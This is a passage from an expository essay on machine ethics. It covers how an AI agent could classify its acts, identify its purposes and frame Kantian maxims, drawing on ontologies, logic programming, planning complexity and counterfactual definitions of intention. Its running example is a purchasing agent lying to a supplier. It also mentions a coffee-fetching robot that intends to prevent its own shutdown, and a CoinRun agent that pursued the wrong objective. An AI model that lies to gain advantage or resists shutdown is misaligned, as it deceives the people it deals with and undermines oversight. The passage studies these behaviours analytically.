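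General-purpose ontologies offer far more types. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology, or SUMO, is an open collection of concepts written in logic, and it classes killing as a kind of destruction. A program using it would describe every murder as an act of destruction, much as in Olson's example. Always using the most specific type could avoid this, but an event can belong to several specific types on different branches, such as a lie and a favour to one's employer, and the hierarchy does not rank them.

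There are also ontologies for ethics, such as IEEE 7007, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021. It gives definitions and axioms for ethically driven robots, covering norms, privacy, accountability and ethical violations. This shared vocabulary helps two systems use "violation" in the same sense, but a robot would still need some way to decide whether what it had just done was a violation.

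One approach is to define each type of act by necessary and sufficient conditions and let a reasoner sort events under the definitions. Anscombe gives a reason to doubt that this can work in general. In her example, a grocer has potatoes carted to her house and left there, so he has supplied her with potatoes. She ordered them, and he supplied them and sent a bill, so she owes him money. If she avoids paying, she may be a bilker. Anscombe calls the facts at each stage "brute relative to" the description at the next.

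If a customer owes a grocer for potatoes, some set of facts must hold, such as that she ordered them and he delivered them with a bill. These facts do not *entail* that she owes the money, because circumstances may be exceptional. The grocer might have agreed to send the potatoes as a prize, with a bill for show. A programmer could not list every exception, since Anscombe points out that one can always imagine a further context that reinterprets the previous one. Inferring the debt also depends on the institutions of buying and selling, which none of these facts describes. Classification therefore needs default rules that allow exceptions.

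### Events, effects and defaults

Answer set programming, which Dyoub and colleagues survey as a tool for machine ethics, provides such rules. A program consists of rules with a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, and a solver computes the sets of conclusions that the rules support. A condition marked "not" holds if the solver can safely assume that the statement after it is false. A simple rule for lying might be:

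`lie(A, M) ← asserts(A, P, M), believes_false(A, P), not joke(M)`

A default rule can classify message M as a lie by agent A if A asserts P in M and believes P to be false, unless something shows that M is a joke. If later evidence shows that M was a joke, the program withdraws the conclusion. This fits Anscombe's picture of normal cases and exceptions, but the rule covers only the exceptions that somebody has thought to include.

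Applying the rule also requires a record of what happened. The event calculus, a logic of change, can represent which events occur when and which facts they start or end. Facts persist until an event ends them. In *Modelling Moral Reasoning and Ethical Responsibility with Logic Programming*, Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2015) wrote a simplified version for answer set programming and added a model of causality. They tested it on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one, and on the doctrine of double effect, which permits some harms as side effects of a good act but forbids them as means.

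In an encoding of this kind, the agent throws the switch at time 1, which makes it true that the rails lead to the side track. This stays true, so the trolley takes the side track at time 2 and hits a man at time 3. The solver derives that the man is dead, and the causal rules trace his death back to the switch. "The agent killed him" can then follow from the act, the death and the causal link between them. The designers still write the scenario, including what each event requires and causes.

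The same researchers wanted the program to do more of this work. *A Declarative Modular Framework for Representing and Applying Ethical Principles* (2017) criticises systems that embed moral information in the reasoning engine and so give agents ready-made answers. It aims to move the burden of moral reasoning "from the programmer to the program itself". In *ACE modular framework for computational ethics*, Bourgne, Sarmiento and Ganascia (2021) keep the description of events separate from the ethics and specify what further information about the domain each ethical principle needs. This makes it easier to see what people still have to supply.

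Causation is hard to define in cases such as two people independently poisoning the same drink. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) presents an implementation that its subtitle calls "sound and complete", meaning that the program derives exactly the causal claims its definition supports. This does not establish that the definition is right, which is a philosophical question.

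Causes may be enough to identify a killing, but identifying a lie also depends on what the speaker believes. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) uses a richer logic, the deontic cognitive event calculus, which embeds the event calculus in a logic with operators for mental states. Researchers had used earlier versions of this logic to model the false-belief task, a psychological test of whether someone understands that another person's beliefs can be wrong.

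### The hospital claim, step by step

The purchasing agent from the invented example has told its supplier that an order is for a hospital. Suppose it did so by filling in a field on an order form. The classification then takes four steps:

| Type | Evidence | Knowledge used | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utterance | The log shows a form sent at 9:02 with "hospital" in the field for the recipient | Which program controls the account | Another program was using the account |
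| Assertion | The form placed a real order | The convention that this field tells the supplier who the goods are for | The form was a test |
| False assertion | The goods are going to an office | What the address is, and whether the goods stay there | The office buys on behalf of a hospital |
| Lie | The agent read the customer's record at 9:01 | What the agent believed after reading it, and a definition of lying | The agent misread the record |

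A convention makes the utterance an assertion, which Goldman calls conventional generation. The next two steps are what he calls simple generation. Facts about the order make the assertion false, and facts about the agent's beliefs then make it a lie.

The third step depends on how the program treats missing information. If the address is not in the program's list of hospitals, an answer set program can conclude by default that the address is not a hospital. Reasoners for OWL, the standard ontology language of the semantic web, treat missing information as unknown, so they would not classify the assertion as false without further evidence. An answer set program might therefore classify an honest buyer's assertion as a lie because the hospital is too new for the list, while an OWL reasoner would miss many lies.

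The Kantian verdict changes between the second and third steps. If the act is "saying who the order is for", everyone who wants priority can do it honestly, the supplier keeps trusting the answers, and the maxim passes. If the act is "falsely saying that the order is for a hospital", the maxim fails as before.

The fourth step is to decide whether "falsely" belongs in the maxim. An agent that had misread the record would also have made a false assertion, but its maxim would have been to tell the supplier that a hospital order was for a hospital. An agent with an explicit world model could look up what it believed at 9:02, whereas an outside observer has to infer this from the log.

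Philosophers disagree about the definition of lying, which the last step needs. Many require an intention to deceive, and Singh's definition includes a similar condition. Many also count a statement as a lie if the speaker believes it is false, even if it is true. On that view, the program should skip the third step, because a lie need not be a false assertion.

All four classifications are correct, and so are "speeding up a delivery" and "helping the company". The rules for naming acts do not determine which classification the agent was relying on to reach its purpose. The agent would have to consult its plan to find out.

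### Mikhail's act trees

The legal scholar John Mikhail has worked out in more detail how people might get from a story to a type of act. Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) compares moral judgement to grammar. Speakers can tell whether a sentence is grammatical without being able to state the rules, and Mikhail thinks people likewise classify acts using legal concepts that they have never learned explicitly. An act tree is a diagram of the result, based on Goldman's level-generation. Mikhail's conversion rules build it in five steps:

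1. Put the events in order of time.
2. Break down the verbs into causes and effects, so that "she killed him" becomes "she did something that caused him to die".
3. Mark the effects as good or bad. A death is bad, and preventing a bad effect is good.
4. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, assume that the agent intends the good effects and not the bad ones. The good effect is then the end, whatever leads to it is a means, and everything else is a side effect.
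5. Identify legally significant acts, such as battery (roughly, harmful contact without consent), and place them in the tree.

In the standard trolley case, the trunk of the tree runs from throwing the switch to turning the trolley to saving the five. The trolley's impact on the one man is a battery, but it is on a side branch because the five would be safe even if his track were empty. In the footbridge case, someone saves the five by pushing a man into the trolley's path. Here the battery is on the trunk because his body has to stop the trolley, but his death is still on a side branch because the five would be saved even if he survived. Most people accept the first act and reject the second, which Mikhail explains by a prohibition on intentional battery together with the principle of double effect.

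An artificial agent could borrow most of this procedure, but the third and fourth steps need care. The third brings in values before anyone has named the act. The fourth is a charitable guess about a stranger, and an agent classifying its own behaviour should use its actual plan instead. Otherwise, the purchasing agent could describe its lie as a side effect of helping the company.

In *Any Animal Whatever*, Mikhail (2013) applied legal categories to the 25 "personal" dilemmas from a 2001 brain-imaging study by Joshua Greene and colleagues. Greene's team had concluded that emotion drives people's rejection of the acts in these stories. Mikhail found that 22 of the 25 describe what is at first sight purposeful battery or intentional homicide, two describe rape or sexual battery, and one describes a negligent failure to rescue. Of the 19 "impersonal" dilemmas, only five involve battery, and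 only one of those is purposeful. The two groups therefore differ in the types of act they contain, and Mikhail argues that people feel the emotion because they have already classified the act.

These counts support the idea that act types matter to human judgement, but they do not show that a program could classify acts, because Mikhail did the classifying himself. *Universal moral grammar* describes its evidence for an innate moral faculty as modest. *The Mental Representation of Human Action* (Levine, Leslie and Mikhail, 2018) recommends act trees as a tool for theorists, who draw the diagrams themselves.

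### MoralDM: from simplified English to logic

In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues (2008) built MoralDM, a program that produced some of its own formal cases. MoralDM models how people decide dilemmas and does not apply Kant's test. They wanted to avoid "tailorability", their term for the risk that researchers who encode a case by hand choose whatever representation makes their program work. This resembles the Kantian worry about tailoring a maxim, but it arises earlier, when somebody describes the situation.

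A human first rewrites each dilemma in simplified English. A language system then translates it semi-automatically into logic, using a dictionary, a grammar and 1.2 million facts from ResearchCyc, a large ontology of everyday knowledge. In one dilemma, a convoy is carrying food to a refugee camp. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first would die. The system creates an event of the type "ordering", in which the listener gives the order and the convoy receives it. It infers from the word "you" and the description of what is possible that the listener has a choice between giving the order and doing nothing.

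The program does classify the act, but a human did part of the classification when rewriting the story. In the original, the listener may "tell" the convoy to go to the second camp. The simplified version uses "ordering", so the program took its act type from a verb that a human had chosen. The original also says that 100 people will die "as a result", while the simplified version states outright that the order will *cause* their deaths.

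MoralDM then checks for sacred values, values that people refuse to trade off, such as human life. Its designers stored a list of these and wrote rules for detecting them. If a choice would violate one and the difference in outcomes is not large enough, the program selects inaction. It also searches for similar dilemmas that it has already solved and copies the decision.

In the first experiment, MoralDM made the same choice as most human participants in all 8 dilemmas. In the second, it matched them in 11 out of 12, but the language system could translate only 4 of the dilemmas, which were in simplified English, so the researchers encoded the other 8 by hand. The rules alone matched the participants' choice in 8. They failed, for example, on a dilemma about Israeli settlements, because the program had no information that land could be a sacred value. MoralDM found the answer by analogy with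 other cases, such as one about a nature reserve. These scores measure agreement with people's decisions. The closest thing to a score for classification is the 4 out of 12 dilemmas that the language system could translate.

A third experiment tested the analogies on their own with 254 collections of solved cases. Larger collections produced more correct answers, mainly because the program left fewer cases unanswered. The share of wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, not a significant change. A later paper, *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy*, points out that MoralDM compares each new case with every old one, which would be intractable with as much knowledge as a human has. The paper replaces this exhaustive comparison with a model of how people retrieve similar memories.

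Programs can also learn rules from examples. Inductive logic programming searches for rules that, together with background knowledge, account for labelled cases. Dyoub and colleagues describe several ethical systems that use it, including MedEthEx, which advises on medical dilemmas. MedEthEx learns when one action is preferable to another, after humans have described how far each action satisfies or violates certain duties. A similar program might learn what counts as a lie, but humans would have to label the example cases. Language models have since removed the need for simplified English, though they too learned their act types from human descriptions.

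### Whether "murder" already carries a verdict

If "murder" means wrongful killing, an agent that classifies its act as murder has already judged it wrong before applying Kant's test. Olson's proof does not depend on the killing being wrongful, and it still works if "kill" replaces "murder" throughout. An agent could therefore classify the act as killing and use the purpose to distinguish Karli from someone who kills in self-defence.

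The law of battery suggests how to separate the factual part of an act type from the rest. Mikhail compares two editions of the *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law. The first defines harmful battery by five elements: an act, an intention to make harmful or offensive contact, harmful contact, a lack of consent and a lack of privilege (a legal justification such as self-defence). The second keeps only the first three elements in its definition and treats consent and privilege as defences in other sections. Under the three-part definition, a surgeon's incision may count as battery at first sight, but the patient's consent provides a defence.

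A program could look for the first three elements in a causal model and a record of intentions. Consent is also largely a matter of fact, although whether someone consented freely may not be. But privilege depends on when force is justified, so an agent that used the five-part definition would need a moral or legal theory before it could name the act. With the three-part definition, it could classify the act first and leave the justification to Kant's test.

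Even the ordinary concept of intention may not be purely factual. In an experiment that the philosopher Joshua Knobe published in 2003, participants read about a company chairman who starts a profitable programme without caring how it affects the environment. When the programme harmed the environment, most said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped, most said the help was not intentional. Software trained to recognise intentions from human labels would probably learn this asymmetry, so its classification of an act as battery would already contain some moral judgement.

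Anscombe would not have wanted to remove such judgements from the names of acts. She proposed giving up the word "wrong" in its special moral sense and asking instead whether an act is unjust or untruthful, and she thought the answer would sometimes be clear at once. Punishing someone in court for a crime he clearly did not commit is unjust whatever the circumstances. Taking someone's machine is normally unjust, but may not be if blowing it up would divert a flood. Whether a late payment is unjust depends on "what's reasonable", and Anscombe held that nobody can in principle give a rule for this beyond a few examples. Her view favours programs that compare cases, as MoralDM does, over programs that apply definitions.

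An ontology can also affect the verdict by leaving types out. Suppose the purchasing agent's software has a type for "priority request" but none for "false claim". It would correctly classify the message to the supplier as a priority request, and everyone can make priority requests without contradiction. Whoever wrote the ontology would therefore have made the lie permissible without using any moral terms.

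## Working out the purpose from a causal or planning model

An agent that plans already has much of what it needs to find the purpose of its act. Its plan predicts what each step will cause, so a program can change one predicted effect and check whether the agent would still have a reason to act. The purchasing agent expects its lie to make the supplier believe something false, get its order shipped first and delay another buyer. Only the early shipment belongs in the maxim as its purpose. In the simplest systems, a human declares the goal and the program computes only the means. More ambitious systems also compute the goal from the agent's preferences or behaviour.

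### Kantian causal agency models

Lindner and Bentzen (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, work with a different version of Kant's principle from the Formula of Universal Law. It requires an agent to treat humanity "never merely as a means to an end", but always also as an end. To apply it, a program has to know what the agent's ends are and which people the agent uses to reach them. Lindner and Bentzen represent this in a Kantian causal agency model, which has eight components. In their example, Bob gives Alice flowers because Celia will be happy to see Alice so pleased:

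| Component | In the flowers example |
|---|---|
| Actions | Bob gives flowers |
| Background facts | None |
| Consequences | Alice is happy; Celia is happy |
| Causal equations | Alice is happy if Bob gives flowers; Celia is happy if Alice is |
| Goals of each action | Celia is happy |
| Persons | Bob, Alice and Celia |
| Who benefits or suffers from what | Alice benefits from her own happiness, and Celia from hers |
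| The situation | Bob does give the flowers |

In these models, one thing causes another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. Lindner and Bentzen define two readings of treating someone as a means. On Reading 1, an agent treats a person as a means if the act causes something that both affects that person and helps to cause a goal. On Reading 2, it is enough that the act, or anything it causes, affects the person. An agent treats someone as an end if at least one of the act's goals benefits them and none harms them. An act is permissible if the agent treats no one as a means without also treating them as an end.

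Bob's gift fails on both readings. Alice's happiness affects her and causes Celia's, so Bob treats Alice as a means, but his only goal benefits Celia. Nobody suffers, and Lindner and Bentzen point out that utilitarianism and the principle of double effect would both permit the gift. If Bob adds Alice's happiness to his goals, the gift becomes permissible. Likewise, for a taxi ride to be permissible, passengers have to include the driver's earnings among their goals.

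The two readings lead to different conclusions about the trolley problem. Bentzen and Lindner (2017), in the conference version of the paper, conclude that diverting the trolley is permissible on Reading 1, because the death of the man on the side track does not help to save the five. On Reading 2 it is impermissible, because the act affects him and none of its goals benefits him. Bentzen and Lindner leave the choice of reading to whoever builds the model.

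A human also enters the goals and the effects on people. Lindner and Bentzen implemented the test in a software library called HERA, which reads each case from a file with one entry for goals and another for who benefits or suffers. In the flowers example, the two versions of the file describe the same gift and the same two happy people, and differ only in the list of goals. An agent that filled in this list itself could excuse many uses of other people by listing their well-being among its goals.

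Their model of a false promise is also sparse. Bob borrows 100 dollars from Alice in order to keep the money for ever, which harms her, so the act is impermissible. The program reaches Kant's verdict without representing the deception, because the model has no variable for what Alice believes. If Bob had stolen the money instead, only the name of the act would need to change.

### Finding the means in a plan

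A planning program starts from an initial state, a goal and a list of actions with their preconditions and effects, and searches for a plan, which is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2019), in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, use the plan to work out which of its effects are means to the goal. They add events that happen at fixed times whatever the agent does, such as a trolley moving forward, and give every action and fact a moral value.

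To check whether a fact is a means to the goal, the program proceeds as follows:

1. It finds every action in the plan that produces the fact.
2. It deletes the fact from the effects of some of these actions.
3. It runs the altered plan, skipping any action whose preconditions no longer hold.
4. If the goal fails, the fact was a means. If the goal survives, the program tries another combination of deletions.

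In the ordinary trolley case, the five still survive when the man's death is deleted from the model, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, the model represents the result of the push as one fact, "the man is dead on the track". Deleting this fact leaves him on the bridge, so the trolley runs on and the five die. The program therefore classifies his death as a means.

That result depends on combining his death and his position in one fact. If the model had separate variables for whether his body blocked the track and whether he was dead, deleting only the death would leave the trolley blocked. His death would then be a side effect, as it is in Mikhail's act trees.

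The program has to try combinations of deletions because several actions may produce the same fact. Suppose an agent switches on a lamp and lights a candle to make an object visible. Deleting the light from only one action leaves the object visible, even though light is a means of seeing it. Always deleting every occurrence also fails. If an agent presses a toggle switch twice, deleting one press changes the lamp's final state, but deleting both does not. If 20 actions produce the same fact, there are 1,048,575 combinations to try.

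Lindner and colleagues prove that no shortcut avoids this difficulty in general, unless some very widely held assumptions in computer science are false. They compare six ethical principles by how hard it is to check a finished plan against each:

| Principle | What shows that a plan is impermissible | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | An action with a negative moral value | Polynomial time |
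| Do no harm | A harm that the agent could avoid by skipping part of the plan | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | A harm that is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | A failure of any of five conditions, one of which is to do no instrumental harm | co-NP-complete |
| Asimov's first law | A different plan that avoids one of the harms | PSPACE-complete |
| Utilitarianism | A reachable outcome with a higher total value | PSPACE-complete |

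Polynomial time means the work grows moderately with the size of the problem. For a co-NP-complete principle, a program can quickly confirm that a plan is impermissible once it has the list of actions or effects to delete, but finding them may take exponentially long. The proof for "do no harm" turns a logical puzzle into a plan. Each variable becomes an action the agent may keep or skip, and the agent can avoid the harm only if some combination solves the puzzle. PSPACE-complete problems are thought to be harder still, because the program has to consider every other plan the agent could have made.

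None of the six principles is the Formula of Universal Law, but a Kantian program could still use the test for means, including on lies. If the purchasing agent's claim no longer produced a false belief, the supplier would not ship the order first, so the false belief is a means of getting priority.

Like the Kantian causal agency models, a planning problem includes its goal from the start. This is enough for an agent with one task. A purchasing agent with standing goals to save money, please customers and avoid complaints would still have to find out which goal explained a particular lie.

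### Intention as a counterfactual

Researchers have proposed formal definitions of intention as a way to work out an agent's purpose. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) reports that they have not agreed on one, and that a standard textbook on multiagent systems calls trying to define it "the road to hell". Many older systems avoid the problem by storing intentions as a basic kind of data, alongside beliefs and desires.

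The most developed alternative is counterfactual: an agent intends an outcome if it would have chosen differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues proposed a definition of this kind in 2015, using influence diagrams, which are graphs of decisions, events and values. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, restated it for causal models. They assume that the agent maximises expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. In a simplified notation, an agent that does *a* intends to affect outcome O if, for some alternative act *b*,

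EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*b*, with O set to the value it would have had under *a*)

and O is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would satisfy the inequality. The left side is what the agent expects from its actual choice. The right side is what it would expect from the alternative if somebody guaranteed O anyway. If the alternative is now at least as good, the agent no longer needs *a*, so O was its reason for doing *a*.

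This example applies the test to the hospital claim, using invented values. The goods are worth 20 to the purchasing agent, priority adds 10, and the risk that the supplier discovers the lie subtracts 1. The lie is therefore worth 20 + 10 − 1 = 29, while an honest order is worth 20.

| Outcome guaranteed | Value of an honest order | Does the agent intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| The order gets priority | 30 | Yes, because 30 is at least 29 |
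| The supplier believes the order is for a hospital | 30, because the belief brings priority | Yes |
| Another buyer's order is late | 20 | No |
| The goods arrive | 20, because they arrive anyway | No |

The agent therefore intends both the supplier's belief and the order's priority, but not the other buyer's delay. The belief is the means and priority is the purpose, because the agent values the belief only for leading to priority. If the supplier believed the claim but shipped the order in its normal turn, the lie would be worth only 19, so the agent would order honestly. The agent would still have everything it wanted if the supplier gave the order priority without believing the claim.

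FULL cannot make this separation with its operator for willing. By Olson's rule R3, an agent that wills something also wills everything that thing implies. Because shipping one order first delays another, an agent that wills the priority of the first also wills the delay of the second. In the stricter logic of *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), the agent's decision problem limits what it can intend, and an agent that intends one statement need not intend every logically equivalent one. A program could still use FULL for the Kantian test if something else identified the purpose first.

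The evidence that people reason this way is limited. In experiments by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues in 2015, participants judged whether it was permissible to divert a trolley. More of them approved when more people were on the main track. When only one person was there, more approved if that person was the agent's brother than if it was a stranger. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take this as evidence that people consider the agent's utilities when judging permissibility, but it does not show that people perform the counterfactual test.

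### Outcomes the agent cannot influence

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, found a fault in the next part of the 2018 definition, which identifies the particular result an agent intends, given the variable it intends to affect. For a surgeon who intends to affect whether a patient lives, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner take the intended result to be the best possible one, survival.

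Ward and colleagues describe a recommendation program that earns utility when a user watches videos. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching and earns the most utility. Although the program cannot make the user fall asleep, the 2018 definition implies that it intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, because that is the best possible result.

Their own definition guarantees an outcome only in the situations where the agent's choice brings it about. Suppose that on some days the supplier has a spare van and ships every order immediately. The purchasing agent then gets priority whether or not it lies, so it does not intend that outcome on those days, though it does on others.

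Ward and colleagues also prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if its causal graph has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to something it values. In the hospital case, no path leads from the other buyer's delay to anything the purchasing agent values, so the program can rule out the delay as an intended outcome without calculating any utilities. Having both paths does not prove intention, because their effect on the agent's choice may be too small to matter.

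The causal graph has to represent what the agent believes. In an old philosophical example, Louis is driving to kill his uncle and is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's model, the pedestrian and the uncle are different people, so he did not intend to kill either of them by losing control of the car. Using the agent's beliefs would also stop a program from attributing to Oedipus a maxim about killing his father.

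Using the agent's beliefs also removes a difficulty in FULL. Under Olson's rule R6, a student who revises for an exam and fails was not revising in order to pass. In *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021), one of Hal Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent is that it must not depend on whether the agent succeeds. The counterfactual test meets this requirement because it uses the student's expectation that revision would help.

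### Several purposes at once

When an agent has more than one purpose, testing one outcome at a time can miss them all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine that Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch, and that each death is worth 50 to him. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. By a test of single outcomes, he would therefore intend neither death. The full definition also tests sets of outcomes. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if both deaths were certain, but he would still have a reason if only one were, so he intends both.

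Requiring the set to be minimal excludes side effects. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to reduce her taxes. If she got only one of these benefits, she would rather keep the money. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but this is not one of her purposes, because the other three outcomes are sufficient without it.

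Minimality can also remove a real purpose. A student values good grades at 10, a job at 10 and studying at −1, and good grades lead to the job. If the grades were guaranteed, the student would get both without studying, for a total of 20, compared with 19 for studying. The grades are sufficient by themselves, so the definition leaves out the job, although the student wants it just as much. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recover it by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment that good grades bring, so that the student intends to get both the grades and the job. Ward and colleagues keep the minimality condition, so their definition has the same problem.

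Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner conjecture that the general problem of searching through sets of outcomes is harder than the co-NP-complete problems in planning. But an agent usually cares about only a few outcomes. A purchasing agent that cares about three has only seven sets to test. If the size of the sets has a fixed limit, the work grows only polynomially with the size of the model.

The purposes the test finds also depend on what the agent compares its act with. The table for the hospital claim used an honest order as the alternative. Suppose the program instead compares the lie with placing no order, which is worth 0. Guaranteeing the goods makes this alternative worth 20, and guaranteeing priority alone makes it worth at most 10. Guaranteeing both makes it worth 30, which is more than the 29 the agent gets by lying. On this comparison, the agent lies to get the goods *and* to get them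 first.

This could change the Kantian verdict. In the universalised world, the supplier still delivers all 100 orders. A maxim of lying to get the goods would therefore pass, while a maxim of lying to get priority would fail. If the agent has both purposes, the test has to check whether the lie would still achieve each one.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest comparing an act with doing nothing, with what people normally expect, or with what society regards as the moral choice. They accept that people may disagree about which comparison to use. For a lie, the natural comparison is probably the honest version of the same act, but an agent would have to classify the act as a lie before it could make that comparison and find the act's purpose.

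### Which intended outcome belongs in the maxim

The counterfactual test usually finds a chain of intended outcomes. The purchasing agent intends the supplier to believe it so that the order ships first. It may want that so that a customer is happy, and want the customer to be happy so that the company makes money. Ward and colleagues see it as an advantage that their definition includes these intermediate steps, which AI safety researchers call instrumental goals. In their example, a robot sent to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, operate the machine and prevent its own shutdown.

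A maxim normally names one purpose, and which purpose it names can determine whether the act is permitted. Korsgaard's job candidate intends both the rival's death and getting the job, but universal murder would frustrate only the aim of getting the job. An agent that treated the nearest intended outcome, the death, as the purpose would therefore permit the murder. It could instead use the final purpose, or test a separate maxim for each intended outcome and reject the act if any maxim failed. Testing each outcome seems safer because a plan depends on every step, though it requires more background facts.

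The choice of variables affects which outcomes can be tested. In another version of the trolley problem, the side track loops back to the main one, and the trolley stops only because it hits a man on the loop. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that if the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If the model has one variable for both, the agent intends his death.

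Some harms that an agent foresees are not part of the chain leading to its goal. Ward and colleagues define what lawyers call direct intent, where the agent wants the outcome for itself or as a means. In a standard legal example, someone puts a bomb on a plane to collect insurance on it. The bomber would still have a motive if the passengers were certain to die anyway, so the bomber does not directly intend their deaths. Ashton's *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021) applies the 2018 definition to this case and adds oblique intent, which covers side effects the agent foresees. Lawyers are still interested in such definitions, and Halpern and Friedenberg (2025) presented *Intents in Actions* at a conference on AI and law.

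A Kantian program that used only direct intent would give the bomber the maxim "blow up a plane to collect the insurance". This maxim would probably fail, since insurers would stop paying if everyone did it, but the deaths would not affect the verdict. Similarly, the drone in Singh's example does not intend to hurt anyone in the hospital next to the weapons factory. The drone's maxim could include the hospital only in the description of the act or its circumstances.

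### Inferring a purpose from behaviour

All these calculations need the agent's utilities and beliefs, which are hard to find in a system that learned from data. Ward and colleagues therefore offer a second definition that uses only behaviour. Someone guarantees an outcome and observes whether the agent then acts differently. If it does, and no smaller change would have had the same effect, the agent intended that outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent always adapts optimally to changes in its environment and departs from its default behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

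They apply the idea to CoinRun, a video game in which a character avoids obstacles to reach a coin. In an experiment by Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues (2022), the coin was always at the far right of the level during training. When the researchers then put the coin directly in front of the agent, the agent ignored it and ran to the end of the level. Guaranteeing the coin did not change the agent's behaviour, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for running right. A second agent, trained on levels with coins in many places, no longer ran to the end when the coin was directly in front of it, so on this definition that agent did intend to get the coin.

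The first agent had learned a different objective from the one its designers rewarded. A maxim based on the reward would be "run right to get the coin", but "run right to reach the end" fits its behaviour better. The purchasing agent could have a similar fault, for example, if its training rewarded early deliveries and hospital orders were the ones that arrived early. A tester could check whether it lies to get priority by giving every order priority and seeing whether it still claims to be buying for a hospital. If it does, the aim of getting priority does not fully explain the lie.

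Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4, a language model released in 2023. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. On the behavioural definition, this change means that GPT-4 gave its first answer in order to get the user medical help. In another test, the researchers gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user mentioned a banana, but continued when the user mentioned an apple. When told that the user would say "banana" only after "monkey", it first tried to get the user to say "monkey". GPT-4 described the same plan in its written reasoning, though a language model's stated purpose may not be its real one.

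These demonstrations are single exchanges, so they do not show how reliably GPT-4 behaves this way. In another of them, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. This result is suspicious because the definition, taken literally, implies that GPT-4 had intended the user to learn how to make explosives.

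Ward and colleagues suggest two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, just as Louis did not recognise his uncle. Or it may have known all along, and the mention of C-4 made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In both cases, the added sentence did more than guarantee an outcome. Testers of the purchasing agent would face the same problem if a message about guaranteed priority also made the agent suspect an audit.

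An agent that cannot predict consequences has a further problem in writing its own maxim. Model-free reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose acts that have led to high rewards, without giving it a model of what those acts cause. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such agents can still have intentions, but it concedes that even someone who knows the reward function may struggle to identify which outcomes an agent intends, and that a simple model-free agent cannot carry out the causal analysis itself. An outside observer would have to supply the purpose in the agent's maxim.

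Observers also have to decide which outcomes to test. In a common example, a mouse runs through a maze towards cheese. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) points out that even after researchers have defined "cheese" and chosen a concept of intention, they still have to settle what counts as *wanting* cheese. The mouse might be seeking the smell, or the corner where it last found food, and a model with a variable only for cheese would not distinguish these purposes. If the purchasing agent's world model had no variable for what the supplier believes, its causal graph would run directly from the message to the early shipment, and none of these tests could identify the false belief as the means of getting that shipment.

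## Choosing which circumstances belong in the maxim

An agent that has named its act and found its purpose still has to decide which facts of the situation to put in its maxim. The purchasing agent that lies to its supplier knows the order number, the date, its company's name and remaining stock, and which orders the supplier ships first. Any of these could follow "when" in its maxim, and the choice can reverse the verdict. Singh calls this a central challenge in Kantian ethics.

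### Tailoring by numbers

Singh's example of tailoring is a person who lies for easy money "when my name is John Doe". Even if every John Doe did this, there would be too few liars to destroy people's trust in what others say, so the lies would still work and the maxim would pass.

In the hospital case, 10 of the supplier's 100 daily orders really are for hospitals, and the supplier honours hospital claims if at least half of them are true. Suppose that on a typical day 5 of the other 90 buyers have run out of stock.

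| Circumstance in the maxim | Buyers who lie | True claims | Does the lie still bring priority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond wanting priority | 90 | 10 of 100 | No |
| The buyer is out of stock | 5 | 10 of 15 | Yes |
| The order number ends in 7 | 9 | 10 of 19 | Yes |
| The buyer is called John Doe | 1 | 10 of 11 | Yes |

The lie will pass if the maxim includes any circumstance that holds for 10 or fewer of the 90 buyers, even an irrelevant one. An order number ending in 7 works as well as an empty warehouse, though only the empty warehouse is a reason for wanting priority.

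Tailored maxims can also fail together even when each passes on its own. If nine of the 90 orders end in each digit, each of the ten maxims of the form "lie when the order number ends in this digit" passes. But if every buyer acts on the maxim for its own order's last digit, all 90 lie and the supplier stops believing any of them.

Kantians can reply that a name is not a real condition. An agent uses a condition to decide when to act and when not to, but John Doe is John Doe in every situation. This reply excludes names but not order numbers, which change from one order to the next.

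Another reply concerns maxims with a very narrow target. The philosopher Allen Wood gives the example of a false promise made on 21 August to a man called Hildreth Milton Flitcraft. If everyone acted on this maxim, Flitcraft would presumably know about it and refuse to lend on that day. By contrast, the supplier might know that a third of hospital claims come from buyers who are out of stock, but it cannot tell which ones, so it goes on honouring all 15.

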